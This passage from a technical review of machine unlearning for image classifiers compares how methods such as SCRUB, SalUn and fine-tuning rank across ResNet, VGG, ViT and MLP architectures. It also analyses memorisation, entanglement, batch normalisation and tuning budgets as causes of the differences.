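| CoUn | 1.39 | 1.31 | 3.80 | 1.30 | 0.85 | 3.91 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 1.65 | 3.27 | 6.09 | 2.11 | 5.79 | 13.95 |
| NegGrad+ | 1.67 | 2.15 | 3.98 | 3.67 | 3.04 | 4.86 |
| NoT | 2.79 | 2.81 | 9.20 | 5.32 | 6.96 | 10.55 |
| SalUn | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.03 | 4.91 | 4.24 | 5.84 |
| Fine-tuning | 3.36 | 3.56 | 14.78 | 6.89 | 7.80 | 21.05 |

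CoUn ranks first and fine-tuning last in all six columns, but the order of the methods between them changes. ℓ1-sparse unlearning is second on ResNet-18 with either 10% or 50% of the data forgotten, but on VGG-16 it is fifth at 10% and fourth at 50%. NegGrad+ is second on VGG-16 and the ViT.

The separate measurements show that some methods fail in different ways on different networks. With 10% of the data forgotten, ℓ1-sparse unlearning nearly matched the target forget accuracy on ResNet-18, but on VGG-16 its forget accuracy was 6.3 points too high. SalUn's gap in forget accuracy shrank from 3.9 points on ResNet-18 to 0.2 on VGG-16, but its retain accuracy fell further below retraining, by 7.1 points compared with 1.4 on ResNet-18. Its average gap is nearly the same on the two networks (2.95 and 3.13), so the average doesn't show this change. NegGrad+ lost almost no retain accuracy on ResNet-18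 but lost 4.8 points on VGG-16.

Fine-tuning showed the largest difference between architectures. With 10% of the data forgotten, it left forget accuracy 28 points too high on the ViT, compared with about 7 or 8 points on the other two networks. Anyone who tested fine-tuning only on ResNet-18 would badly underestimate how much a transformer retains.

The retrained models' scores, which unlearning methods try to match, also vary by architecture. With 10% of the data forgotten, the retrained models scored 75.7% on the forget set for ResNet-18, 66.8% for VGG-16 and 61.3% for the ViT. Their MIA efficacies were 48.4%, 40.7% and 61.8%, respectively. A forget accuracy of 67% would almost match the retrained model on VGG-16 but be about nine points too low on ResNet-18, so raw scores from different architectures can't be ranked together.

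Results can also vary more between runs on one architecture than on another. When NoT forgot 10% of the data, the standard deviation of retain accuracy was 0.01 points on ResNet-18 and 4.28 on VGG-16, rising to 7.94 on VGG-16 when it forgot half the data. Ten runs may therefore be enough for NoT on ResNet-18 but too few on VGG-16.

### Forgetting a class with ResNet-18 and VGG-19

The results differ for class forgetting. *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (2025), which includes the automobile-and-truck attack described earlier, tests the same methods on ResNet-18 and VGG-19. The experiments delete each CIFAR-10 class (5,000 images) in turn and ten of the CIFAR-100 classes (500 images each), with three random seeds.

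The next table shows how far each method's accuracy on the remaining classes fell below that of a retrained model. The scores seem to come from held-out images, since the original ResNet-18 reaches only 94.7% on CIFAR-10. SVD unlearning suppresses the features that distinguish the forgotten class. L2UL combines gradient ascent with penalties that limit changes to the features and weights. TREW, the paper's own method, trains the model to spread the forgotten class's probability over the other classes, giving more to similar classes.

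| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Retrained model's accuracy* | *94.8* | *93.5* | *78.3* | *69.5* |
| TREW | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| SVD | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 1.6 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.3 |
| SalUn | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| SCRUB | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 10.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.6 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 7.2 |
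| L2UL | 7.0 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.2 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| Random relabelling | 10.1 | 7.9 | 7.3 | 10.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the methods rank fairly similarly by accuracy on ResNet-18 and VGG-19. Excluding the paper's own methods, SVD, ℓ1-sparse unlearning and SCAR (which moves the images to be forgotten towards the nearest wrong class) keep the most accuracy on both networks. SCRUB ranks fifth of the ten established methods on ResNet-18 and fourth on VGG-19.

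On CIFAR-100, SCRUB ranks first of ten methods on ResNet-18 but eighth on VGG-19. ℓ1-sparse unlearning drops from fifth to last, while L2UL rises from eighth to second. SCRUB falls by more than nine points relative to retraining, far more than its standard deviations of 1.1 and 1.3. The networks and methods are the same as in the CIFAR-10 test, so the effect of the architecture must depend on the dataset or on the smaller forget set.

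Privacy results changed much less between architectures. On CIFAR-100, SCRUB's MIA efficacy was 87.7% on ResNet-18 and 89.0% on VGG-19, against a target of 100%. SalUn scored 98.7% on ResNet-18 and nearly 100% on VGG-19. SCRUB's damage to VGG-19 does not show up in the MIA results.

The CIFAR-10 tests also apply the automobile-and-truck attack to each deleted class. SalUn scored 9.6% on ResNet-18 and 8.6% on VGG-19, and SCRUB scored 10.2% and 14.1%, while the retrained models scored about 95% and 94%. The failure therefore occurs on VGG-19 as well as ResNet-18.

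*On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* averages the gaps for that attack, MIA efficacy and the two accuracies. In some rows of the published averages, positive and negative errors cancel. Recalculating every average from absolute gaps raises the figure for gradient ascent on VGG-19 from 15.4 to 22.6 points. After this correction, the leading established methods rank in the same order on both networks: fine-tuning (5.8 points on ResNet-18 and 5.4 on VGG-19), SCAR (7.2 and 6.8) and SVD (7.9 and 8.2). SCRUB is last on both. The methods differ so much on the truck-style attack that it mostly determines this order, which helps explain why the order varies less between networks than the order on accuracy alone.

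### The MLP evidence

Only one of these studies compares an MLP with another architecture on the same images. In *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning*, Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues (2026) tested LeNet-5 and a three-layer MLP on MNIST, and ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. They used five seeds and the same unlearning settings for every architecture, and trained the models to similar test accuracies before unlearning.

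The forget set was the 30% of training images whose gradients were most closely aligned with the average gradient, a choice meant to make deletion difficult. The comparison covers only two related methods, AGU and SRAGU. AGU gives larger updates to the weights most sensitive to the forget set. SRAGU, the paper's own method, also reduces the updates in layers whose weights look unstable on a statistical test.

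The table shows test accuracy and the largest difference from the retrained model on any forgotten image. This difference is the sum of the absolute differences in class probabilities, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

| Dataset and architecture | AGU, test accuracy | SRAGU, test accuracy | AGU, largest difference | SRAGU, largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 87.98 | 89.33 | 0.084 | 0.015 |
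| MNIST, MLP | 87.40 | 88.95 | 0.090 | 0.018 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 61.22 | 61.89 | 0.162 | 0.030 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 60.95 | 61.60 | 0.170 | 0.034 |

SRAGU does better in every comparison, and moving from LeNet-5 to an MLP lowers test accuracy by only about half a point for either method. The methods rank in the same order on a third measure, the average KL divergence from the retrained model's probabilities. Taken at face value, these results are good evidence of stability, but there are several reasons to doubt the numbers, and the comparison doesn't include attack success or running time.

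The retrained ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 varies between tables (67.9%, 74.3% and 91.2%) for what seems to be the same task, with 10% of the data chosen by the same rule. One table also gives a nonzero distance between the retrained model and itself. In the 30% task, the retrained ResNet-18 scores 93.2% on test images and SRAGU scores 61.9%, although their probabilities supposedly differ by no more than about 0.03 on any forgotten image. A model that matches retraining so closely on one set of images seems unlikely to score 31 points lower on another. The update rule, as printed, also lowers the loss on the forget set, which would train the model further on the images it should forget.

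This leaves very little reliable evidence about MLPs. Fine-tuning, SCRUB and SalUn are standard comparison methods on ResNet-18, but none of these studies tests them on both an MLP and a convolutional network trained on the same images. Partohaghighi and colleagues run SCRUB and SalUn on an MLP, but on census-style income records, not images.

### Speed on different architectures

Running times are hard to compare across architectures because larger networks often run on better hardware. Liu and colleagues ran LeNet-5 on a single RTX 3090 GPU and ResNet-18 on two servers with much faster A100 GPUs. Retraining on CIFAR-10 took 414 seconds for LeNet-5 and 424 for ResNet-18, but these similar times don't mean the two models need similar amounts of computation. Early stopping also affects these times, because training ended after ten epochs without improvement on the validation set.

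Speed-up is a fairer basis for comparison. On CIFAR-10, IAU's speed-up was 32 on LeNet-5 and 22 on ResNet-18. Bad Teacher's speed-ups were 18 and 21, and random relabelling's were 13 and 11. Fisher forgetting took three times as long as retraining on LeNet-5 and seven times as long on ResNet-18. The methods ranked in the same order by time for both networks on both datasets, except that USGD and random relabelling tied on LeNet-5.

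The speed-up of a single method can vary much more. Sula and colleagues timed ReMI on UTKFace:

| Forget set | Small CNN | ResNet-18 | Xception | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.1 | 92.8 | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 82.3 | 2.5 | 10.4 |
| 25% | 12.5 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 5.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

With 10% forgotten, ReMI was 82 times faster than retraining on ResNet-18 and 2.5 times faster on Xception. At 25%, it was slower than retraining on Xception. Retraining always took 13 to 18 minutes, so almost all the variation in speed-up comes from the unlearning times. The average speed-up of about 3.5 is not a good summary for any of the architectures.

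Khalil and colleagues measured computation in floating-point operations. With 10% of CIFAR-100 forgotten, fine-tuning needed 3.8 times less computation than retraining on ResNet-18, 4.6 times less on VGG-16 and 15 times less on the ViT. However, fine-tuning also left forget accuracy 28 points too high on the ViT. Of the six methods, SalUn needed the least computation on all three architectures and CoUn needed the most.

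### Which rankings held

The results that are most stable across architectures tend to favour each paper's own method. CoUn, SRAGU and TREW outperform the established methods on every architecture in their own papers' main comparisons, and IAU always ranks first or second on average in the CIFAR-10 and SVHN tests. These results are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear, because authors choose the settings, competitors and measures. Results for the established methods are more informative, and the rankings of several of these methods change between architectures.

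Cadet and colleagues, who had no method of their own to promote, found some evidence that unlearning methods rank similarly across architectures. With both ResNet-18 and TinyViT, Masked Small Gradients was always in the best group for indiscernibility, while gradient ascent never was. However, the groups are broad, so a method could move a few places in the ranking without changing group, and neither architecture is an MLP or a VGG network.

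The reversals don't support a simple rule about which architecture is hardest. VGG-19 leaked the most under ReMI on three datasets but not on FashionMNIST. SCRUB did about as well on VGG-19 as on ResNet-18 when forgetting a CIFAR-10 class, but much worse on VGG-19 with CIFAR-100. A result on one architecture and dataset therefore doesn't reliably predict the result on another architecture, even within the same paper.

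| Study and architectures | Rankings that held | Rankings that reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: LeNet-5 and ResNet-18 | Running time, in nearly the same order on CIFAR-10 and SVHN | Random relabelling: from best or joint best average rank to worst, on both datasets |
| Sula and colleagues: small CNN, ResNet-18, Xception and VGG-19 | VGG-19 leaks most on three datasets, at every forget-set size | The small CNN leaks most on FashionMNIST; ReMI has the best efficacy score on the CNN and Fisher forgetting on ResNet-18 for large forget sets |
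| Khalil and colleagues: ResNet-18, VGG-16 and ViT | CoUn first and fine-tuning last on average gap | ℓ1-sparse unlearning: second on ResNet-18, fourth or fifth on the others |
| *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning*: ResNet-18 and VGG-19 | On CIFAR-10, the leading established methods and SCRUB's last place on average gap | On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the remaining classes: SCRUB from first to eighth of ten, L2UL from eighth to second |
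| Partohaghighi and colleagues: LeNet-5 and MLP; ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 | SRAGU ahead of AGU (doubtful data) | None, with only two methods compared |
| Cadet and colleagues: ResNet-18 and TinyViT | Masked Small Gradients always in the best group for indiscernibility, gradient ascent never | Small changes of place would not show up in the groups |

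## Why a change of architecture changes the result

A new architecture can change how much a network memorises, how closely it links forgotten images to retained ones, how its weights respond to an update, which weights an unlearning method can change, and how much compute each step takes. Some of these explanations have stronger evidence than others. An explanation is *tested* if an experiment varied the relevant property and little else, *supported* if results fit it but other things changed too, and *conjectured* if it rests on reasoning alone.

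### Memorisation: tested on images, supported for architectures

The usual definition of memorisation comes from Feldman. For a training procedure $A$ and an image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the memorisation score is

$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus i)}[f(x_i)=y_i],$$

the chance that a model gets the image right after training on it, minus the chance without it. Averaged over a random forget set, the score is roughly the original model's training accuracy minus its test accuracy. That difference is how far forget accuracy has to move.

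The gap between training and test accuracy also determines how well a simple attack works before unlearning. An attacker who guesses that the training data included only the examples the model classifies correctly has an accuracy of 50% plus half the gap. Cadet and colleagues' CIFAR-100 model has a gap of 42 points before unlearning, so this attack would be 71% accurate, close to the 73% that their loss-based attack reached.

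The next table compares two invented networks with the same test accuracy. It assumes that retraining leaves test accuracy at 60%.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100 | 64 |
| Test accuracy | 60 | 60 |
| Forget-accuracy gap with no unlearning | 40 | 4 |
| Simple attack's accuracy with no unlearning | 70 | 52 |
| Gap after a method covers half the distance | 20 | 2 |

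The method closes half the gap on both networks, yet the gap that remains on B is ten times smaller. Even leaving B unchanged gives a better result than applying the method to A. A LeNet-5 or MLP too small to fit its training images closely would resemble B. Large networks have ample capacity to memorise. Cadet and colleagues cite a finding by Zhang and colleagues that they easily fit randomly labelled data, which contains no pattern to learn. The difference between networks also depends on the training recipe, not only on architecture.

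*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* tests the effect of memorisation by separately unlearning the 3,000 training images with the lowest memorisation scores and the 3,000 with the highest. It uses a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-100. For each of the forget, retain and test sets, it subtracts the gap to retraining, as a fraction, from 1. The "tug-of-war" score is the product of these three values, so a score of 1 means a perfect match with retraining.

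| Model | CIFAR-10, least memorised | CIFAR-10, most memorised | CIFAR-100, least memorised | CIFAR-100, most memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Retrained model's forget accuracy* | *99.7* | *23.4* | *99.9* | *2.6* |
| Original | 0.988 | 0.231 | 0.983 | 0.026 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.933 | 0.760 | 0.974 | 0.768 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.965 | 0.661 | 0.986 | 0.889 |
| SCRUB | 0.988 | 0.780 | 0.982 | 0.594 |
| SalUn | 0.774 | 0.886 | 0.964 | 0.538 |
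| Random relabelling | 0.709 | 0.877 | 0.770 | 0.409 |

On the least memorised images, the original model is almost a perfect answer. On the most memorised ones it is close to useless.

The CIFAR-10 columns also show how memorisation can reverse a ranking. SalUn and random relabelling are the two worst methods on the least memorised images and the two best on the most memorised. SalUn cut forget accuracy to 81% on the least memorised images, where a retrained model gets nearly all of them right, and to 32% on the most memorised, where the target was 23%. An architecture that memorised more could therefore reorder the methods with no other change. The paper describes relabelling methods as doing better on more memorised data, but this isn't a general rule, because both did much worse on such data in CIFAR-100.

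These experiments change the images and not the network, so they support memorisation as an explanation for differences between architectures but don't prove it. The paper repeated the test on Tiny-ImageNet with ResNet-18 and VGG-16, and found the same pattern on both. For that test, it replaced the memorisation score with a measure that is faster to compute, the model's average confidence in the correct label over all training epochs. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025), a language-model paper, objects to the amount of computation the exact scores need. The objection is fair, since the published figures imply that computing them takes roughly 950 times as long as one retraining on CIFAR-10. The faster measure takes 17% as long as one retraining and has a rank correlation of −0.80 with the exact score.

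Memorisation can't explain all of the difference between architectures, because a network that is less exposed before unlearning can be more exposed afterwards. On STL-10, before the ReMI method of Sula and colleagues removed 10% of the data, their attack recognised 83.5% of the forget set in VGG-19 and 100% in ResNet-18. Afterwards, it recognised 52.8% in VGG-19 and 0.9% in ResNet-18.

### Entanglement: tested in language models

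Unlearning most harms performance on retained images that resemble the forget set, as Dolgova and Stich found with couches. Cheng and colleagues leave such images out of their first training stage because the gradients conflict. Architectures learn different features, so they may differ in how much forgetting one image harms performance on another.

*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* measures entanglement with features from just before the last layer:

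$$\text{ES}=\frac{V_r+V_f}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert\mu_r-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_f-\mu\rVert^2\right)}.$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_f$ are the centres of the retain and forget images, $V_r$ and $V_f$ are the average squared distances of the images in each set from their centre, and $\mu$ is the centre of all the training data. The score is high when the two sets spread widely around nearly the same point. The experimenters sorted the images by distance from $\mu$ and took forget sets of 3,000 images from different parts of the list.

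Their Tiny-ImageNet tests include both ResNet-18 and VGG-16. With the least entangled forget set, the untouched model already had a tug-of-war score of 0.92 on ResNet-18 and 0.93 on VGG-16, and no method improved on that by more than 0.003. The two networks differed much more on the most entangled set:

| Model | ResNet-18: forget | ResNet-18: retain | ResNet-18: test | VGG-16: forget | VGG-16: retain | VGG-16: test |
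|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 37.8 | 100.0 | 64.3 | 33.3 | 100.0 | 59.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 60.9 | 100.0 | 63.8 | 30.1 | 81.7 | 45.3 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 45.8 | 99.3 | 59.1 | 40.3 | 88.8 | 49.1 |
| NegGrad+ | 49.9 | 100.0 | 61.4 | 73.5 | 99.8 | 56.7 |
| SalUn | 62.0 | 82.4 | 57.1 | 84.1 | 91.9 | 51.8 |

Fine-tuning failed in opposite ways. On ResNet-18 it did no harm but left forget accuracy 23 points too high. On VGG-16 it came within about three points of the target and lost 18 points of retain accuracy, which is odd for a method that trains only on the retain set. A high learning rate may have damaged the network faster than ten epochs could repair it. The experimenters tuned each method separately for each network, so some of the contrast may come from the settings they chose. Each network's own features also determined its forget sets, so the two networks did not forget the same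 images. (NegGrad+'s forget accuracy on VGG-16 has a confidence interval of ±23 points.)

Entanglement is also hard to separate from memorisation in this design. The untouched ResNet-18's score fell from 0.92 on the least entangled set to 0.38 on the most entangled. This drop can't be collateral damage from unlearning, because the model had not been changed. It occurred because a retrained model gets the more entangled images wrong more often. On CIFAR-10, the average memorisation score rose from 0.08 to 0.39 between the two sets.

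The paper suggests that relabelling methods do badly on entangled data because a wrong label for a forgotten image spreads to its retained neighbours. Its CIFAR-10 results for SalUn don't fit this explanation, since retain accuracy rose from 91% on the least entangled set to almost 100% on the most entangled. SalUn scored low on the most entangled set because it forgot too much, with a forget accuracy of 41% against a target of 77%.

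This score is also of little use for studying random forgetting. The centre of $n$ randomly chosen images differs from $\mu$ only by chance, by a squared distance of about $V/n$, where $V$ is the spread of the whole dataset. The formula then gives a score of about $4n$ for any network. For 3,000 images that is about 12,000, compared with 1,612 for the "high" CIFAR-10 set. A finer measure, such as the similarity between individual forgotten and retained images, might still differ between architectures.

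In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this directly on language models. They trained six networks with the same 254-million-parameter design on the same Wikipedia articles. For a share of the training steps, ranging from none to all across the six networks, biology articles could update only a small reserved group of weights, which separated biology from everything else the network learned. They then unlearned biology from each network.

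At the same level of forgetting, the most separated models lost about four times less performance on retained text than the most entangled one under two of the three unlearning methods. Under the third, the loss was only 1.3 times smaller, and the error bars overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may have changed other properties of the models. But the data and unlearning methods stayed fixed, so the results are good evidence that entanglement inside a model causes collateral damage. They don't show that VGG networks are more entangled than ResNets, because all six models had the same architecture.

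The effect may also depend on the unlearning method. Before unlearning, the language models in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) recalled well-connected facts more easily (average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). After gradient ascent with a penalty to limit other changes, the correlation turned negative in all eight tests (−0.14 to −0.25). After another method, WHP, it stayed positive. These correlations are weak, and they concern links among the forgotten facts more than links to retained ones. But they give one reason a change in entanglement could hurt some methods more than others.

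### Skip connections and uneven layers: conjectured

Sula and colleagues attribute VGG-19's poor results to its lack of skip connections, which they say makes its loss surface (the loss as a function of the weights) highly non-smooth. An unlearning step follows the gradient at the current weights, but on a non-smooth surface that gradient poorly predicts the loss even a short distance away. A step meant to raise the loss on a few images could therefore change many other predictions.

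Their own results give this some support. The attack's success took longer to fall on VGG-19 and the small CNN, which have no skip connections, than on ResNet-18 and Xception, which have them. The small CNN's lower final leakage on most datasets is evidence against this, but it isn't decisive, because skip connections should matter more in a network with 19 layers than in one with five.

A larger problem is that the four networks differ in other ways. ResNet-18 and Xception normally include batch normalisation, while the paper's descriptions of the small CNN and VGG-19 mention none. If those two networks lack it, the comparison can't separate the effect of batch normalisation from that of skip connections. Training ResNet-18 with and without its skip connections would test their effect more cleanly, but Sula and colleagues did not do this. The two versions would be almost the same size, because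 only three of the skip connections contain convolutional weights, about 1.5% of the network's total.

Another explanation, from Partohaghighi and colleagues, is that some layers tolerate updates and others are brittle. They judge a layer by the eigenvalues of a matrix built from its weights. If the largest eigenvalues follow a power law with an exponent between about 2 and 4, they treat the layer as stable and let it change more. They describe this account as explanatory, not a guarantee, and concede that the fit can be noisy in very small layers. LeNet-5's first layer has six filters, so it has at most six eigenvalues, which is very few for fitting a power law. Given the doubts about this paper's figures, its results do little to confirm the idea.

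### Batch normalisation: conjectured

Batch normalisation rescales each channel of a layer's output using its mean and variance in the current batch. The network also keeps running averages of those statistics and uses them after training. ResNet-18 includes batch normalisation as standard, LeNet-5 and plain MLPs usually don't, and VGG networks come with or without it.

Batch normalisation could affect unlearning through its running averages, which can change even when no weight does. By default, each training batch in PyTorch replaces 10% of the average. One epoch of gradient ascent on 5,000 forget images, in batches of 128, takes 40 steps, after which only $0.9^{40}$, or 1.5%, of the old average remains. With a random forget set, the new average would be similar to the old one. If the forget set is all airplanes, the network would end up normalising every image as though it were an airplane.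 This could badly reduce accuracy on the other nine classes, a problem that can't occur in a network without batch normalisation.

Batch normalisation also changes how the size of a weight affects the output. Halving every weight in a convolutional layer has almost no effect if batch normalisation follows, because the normalisation cancels the change in scale. The penalty in ℓ1-sparse unlearning can therefore shrink such weights without removing the information they store. It is not known whether this explains any of the method's different results on ResNet-18 and VGG-16. Training the same VGG with and without batch normalisation would help to find out.

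### Which weights a method can reach: known counts, conjectured effects

Some methods act on particular layers, and the share of the weights in those layers varies widely between networks. The counts below are for 32-by-32 colour images and ten classes. The MLP has two hidden layers of 512 units. The compact VGG-16 ends in one fully connected layer, and the large one has three, two of them with 4,096 units.

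| Network | Parameters | In convolutional layers | In the last layer | In the last two layers | In the last three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 1,841,162 | 0% | 0.3% | 14.5% | 100% |
| LeNet-5 | 62,006 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 17.8% | 95.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 11,173,962 | 99.9% | 0.05% | 21.2% | 42.3% |
| VGG-16, compact | 14,728,266 | 99.9% | 0.03% | 16.1% | 32.1% |
| VGG-16, large | 33,638,218 | 43.7% | 0.1% | 50.0% | 56.3% |

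EU-k, another method in the benchmark by Cadet and colleagues, works like CF-k but resets the last $k$ layers before training them, so the same $k$ erases a different share of each network. With $k=3$, it would erase 32% of the compact VGG-16, 42% of ResNet-18, 56% of the large VGG-16 and the whole MLP, which amounts to full retraining. With $k=1$, it would erase at most 1.4% of any of them, and Cadet and colleagues cite a finding by Goel and colleagues that changing only the final layer often fails to remove the information meant to be forgotten.

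The convolutional weights that Masked Small Gradients resets make up about 30% of all weights in ResNet-18 and in the compact VGG-16, 13% in the large VGG-16 and 1.4% in LeNet-5.

Convolution Transpose depends even more on the type of layer. If it swaps the rows and columns of each filter, which keeps every layer's shape, it moves six of the nine values in a 3-by-3 filter and leaves the three on the diagonal in place. A 1-by-1 filter doesn't change. On LeNet-5, the method would leave over 95% of the weights unchanged because they are in fully connected layers.

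For an MLP, a researcher would have to choose a substitute. Transposing a 512-by-512 weight matrix is possible, but it swaps inputs and outputs, which is a different operation. A closer substitute would rearrange the first layer's weights as if every picture had been flipped along its diagonal.

The shares in the table follow from the design of the networks. How they affect forgetting is still conjecture, because changing a given share of the weights doesn't necessarily remove the same share of the information to be forgotten.

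### Cost and parameter count: derived, with some support

Let $p$ be the number of parameters. The gradient and the diagonal version of the Fisher matrix each have $p$ entries. The full Hessian has $p^2$ entries, and Liu and colleagues estimate that inverting it takes about $p^3$ operations. The table assumes four bytes per number and a processor that performs $10^{14}$ operations per second.

| Network | Gradient or diagonal Fisher, storage | Full Hessian, storage | Full Hessian, time to invert |
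|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.25 MB | 15 GB | 2.4 seconds |
| MLP | 7.4 MB | 14 TB | 17 hours |
| ResNet-18 | 45 MB | 500 TB | 161 days |
| VGG-16, compact | 59 MB | 870 TB | about a year |

ResNet-18 has 180 times as many parameters as LeNet-5, so its gradient takes 180 times the storage and its Hessian 32,000 times. Inverting the Hessian takes nearly six million times as long. An exact second-order update, which requires that inversion, is therefore feasible on LeNet-5 but not on ResNet-18.

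Published methods therefore approximate the Hessian. Liu and colleagues keep a $p^2$ term in their formula for the computation these approximations need, which seems to be an overestimate. Many of them need only the product of the Hessian and a vector, which software can compute with a few times the work of a gradient and without building the matrix.

Parameter count poorly predicts how much computation first-order methods need, because a convolutional layer uses each weight at many positions in the image. ResNet-18 has six times as many parameters as the MLP but needs about 300 times as many multiplications per image (555 million against 1.8 million). The compact VGG-16 has a third more parameters than ResNet-18 but needs 44% fewer multiplications. Retraining needs the same computation per image, so this difference between architectures largely cancels in the ratio of retraining time to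 a first-order method's time. This fits the measurements of Liu and colleagues, who found nearly the same order of running times on LeNet-5 and ResNet-18.

Fisher forgetting was slower than retraining on both networks, although its diagonal matrix is no larger than a gradient. This is probably because it needs the square of each image's gradient. Ordinary training averages the gradients over a batch, which loses the individual gradients, so a simple implementation has to process images one at a time and leaves most of the GPU idle.

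## How to run a fair comparison across architectures

In most published comparisons, something else changed along with the network: the training recipe, the settings of the unlearning methods or the number of runs. A protocol that keeps these steady has six steps:

1. Fix the data splits and the forget sets, and use the same ones for every architecture.
2. Train each architecture to a stated standard.
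3. Retrain several reference models for each architecture.
4. Give every unlearning method the same tuning budget on each architecture.
5. Choose the settings on validation data.
6. Freeze the settings and run all the measurements on fresh seeds.

The order stops later results from influencing earlier choices. Someone who already knows how a method scored can easily find a reason to draw another forget set or retrain the reference.

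### Splits, training and references

If the forget set is chosen at random, a saved list of image indices is enough to give every architecture the same set. If the choice depends on a network's losses or features, the values from one network should determine the forget set for all four architectures. Otherwise, the architectures will be tested on different tasks.

Cadet and colleagues fixed their splits with a single random seed, so all 18 methods had to forget the same images. This makes the comparison fair, but it can't show how much the results depend on which images were chosen. Repeating the comparison with three or more forget sets would show that.

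The training standard is harder to set, because using one recipe for every network can leave the networks trained to different degrees. Cadet and colleagues chose versions of ResNet-18 and TinyViT with about 11 million weights each, and trained both on CIFAR-100 for 182 epochs with the same learning rate and batch size. The original ResNet-18 classified 98% of the retain set correctly, but the original TinyViT classified only 87% correctly. The retrained TinyViT reached 100%, although the paper lists the same training settings for original and retrained models.

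Before any unlearning, TinyViT's retain accuracy was 87%, 13 points below the reference model's 100%. Fine-tuning raised it to 100%, which counts as a perfect match with the reference, but the gain may mostly come from completing the original model's unfinished training. NegGrad+ left it at 84%, which is 16 points below the reference but only 3 points below where it started.

It seems better to give each architecture its own training recipe and a common stopping rule, such as ten epochs without an improvement in validation accuracy. The original and retrained models should then have nearly the same retain accuracy. If they don't, their training differed in more than the forget set. Forcing all four architectures to the same test accuracy is a poor default, because a ResNet that stops early enough to match an MLP has had little time to memorise its training data. Matching test accuracy would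 be a useful extra experiment for testing whether memorisation explains the differences between architectures.

Authors should also state which methods did not start from the same original model as the rest. Li and colleagues shrank ResNet-18 to 40% of its size for Fisher forgetting and L-CODEC, and trained the network for amnesiac unlearning for 50 epochs instead of 200. They list a separate original model for Fisher forgetting, with a test accuracy of 81.2%, but none for L-CODEC, so part of the damage L-CODEC appears to cause may come from the smaller network.

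Each architecture needs its own references, preferably five or more retrained models from different seeds. The noise calculations below depend on them.

### Why the tuning budget changes the ranking

Most unlearning methods work only within a certain range of learning rates, epochs and loss weights. If a share $q$ of the possible settings works well, then $n$ random tries find at least one of them with probability

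$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

After 20 tries, a method with $q=5\%$ has a 64% chance of success and a method with $q=1\%$ has an 18% chance. After 300 tries, the first is practically certain to succeed and the second has a 95% chance. A small number of tries therefore favours methods that are easy to tune, even if a harder one would do better once tuned. The workable range may also move when the architecture changes, so settings found on ResNet-18 are not a fair test of the same method on an MLP.

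Tuning budgets can be unequal without anyone intending it. Li and colleagues say that they used the settings from each method's original paper, but for the first-order method they list unlearning rates of 0.04, 0.08 and, for removing poisoned data, 0.00003, so the rate evidently changed with the task. That method came fairly close to retraining when it had to forget part of one class, and a task-specific rate may have helped.

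Two benchmarks of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 suggest how much settings matter. Cadet and colleagues gave every method 300 tuning runs and found Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose strongest across nine combinations of dataset and architecture. Li and colleagues ran these two methods with their published settings, which came from the age-guessing competition run by Triantafillou and colleagues.

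The table shows each model's accuracy minus the retrained model's accuracy in the same study, in percentage points. "Tuned" results come from Cadet and colleagues, who used a random forget set of 10%. "Published" results come from the most similar task in Li and colleagues, which used 1,000 forget images from all classes.

| Model | Forget accuracy, tuned | Forget accuracy, published | Test accuracy, tuned | Test accuracy, published | Share of retraining time, tuned | Share of retraining time, published |
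|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +9 | +9.9 | −2 | +0.3 | – | – |
| Convolution Transpose | −5 | −21.9 | −6 | −27.4 | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Masked Small Gradients | −2 | −2.2 | −4 | −8.7 | 14.7% | 2.4% |
| SCRUB | −2 | +9.9 | −2 | +0.3 | 38.9% | 3.0% |
| FCS | −1 | +9.8 | −3 | −0.7 | 4.4% | 3.8% |
| SalUn | +3 | +8.5 | −3 | −0.3 | 5.5% | 8.0% |
| Bad Teacher | 0 | +8.6 | −3 | −0.5 | 1.9% | 0.4% |

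In the study that used published settings, Convolution Transpose's test accuracy was about 66%, which was 27 points below retraining. In the study that tuned the methods, it was six points below. Masked Small Gradients scored about the same in both studies (83–84% and 83%), but it was about nine points below retraining in the first and four in the second.

With published settings, SCRUB, FCS, SalUn and Bad Teacher kept the network accurate but made it forget almost nothing. After tuning, all four came within three points of the target forget accuracy. Convolution Transpose was the worst of the six methods on both accuracy measures even after tuning, so its high overall ranking does not come from its accuracy on CIFAR-10.

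Tuning can't take all the credit, because the studies differ in other ways:

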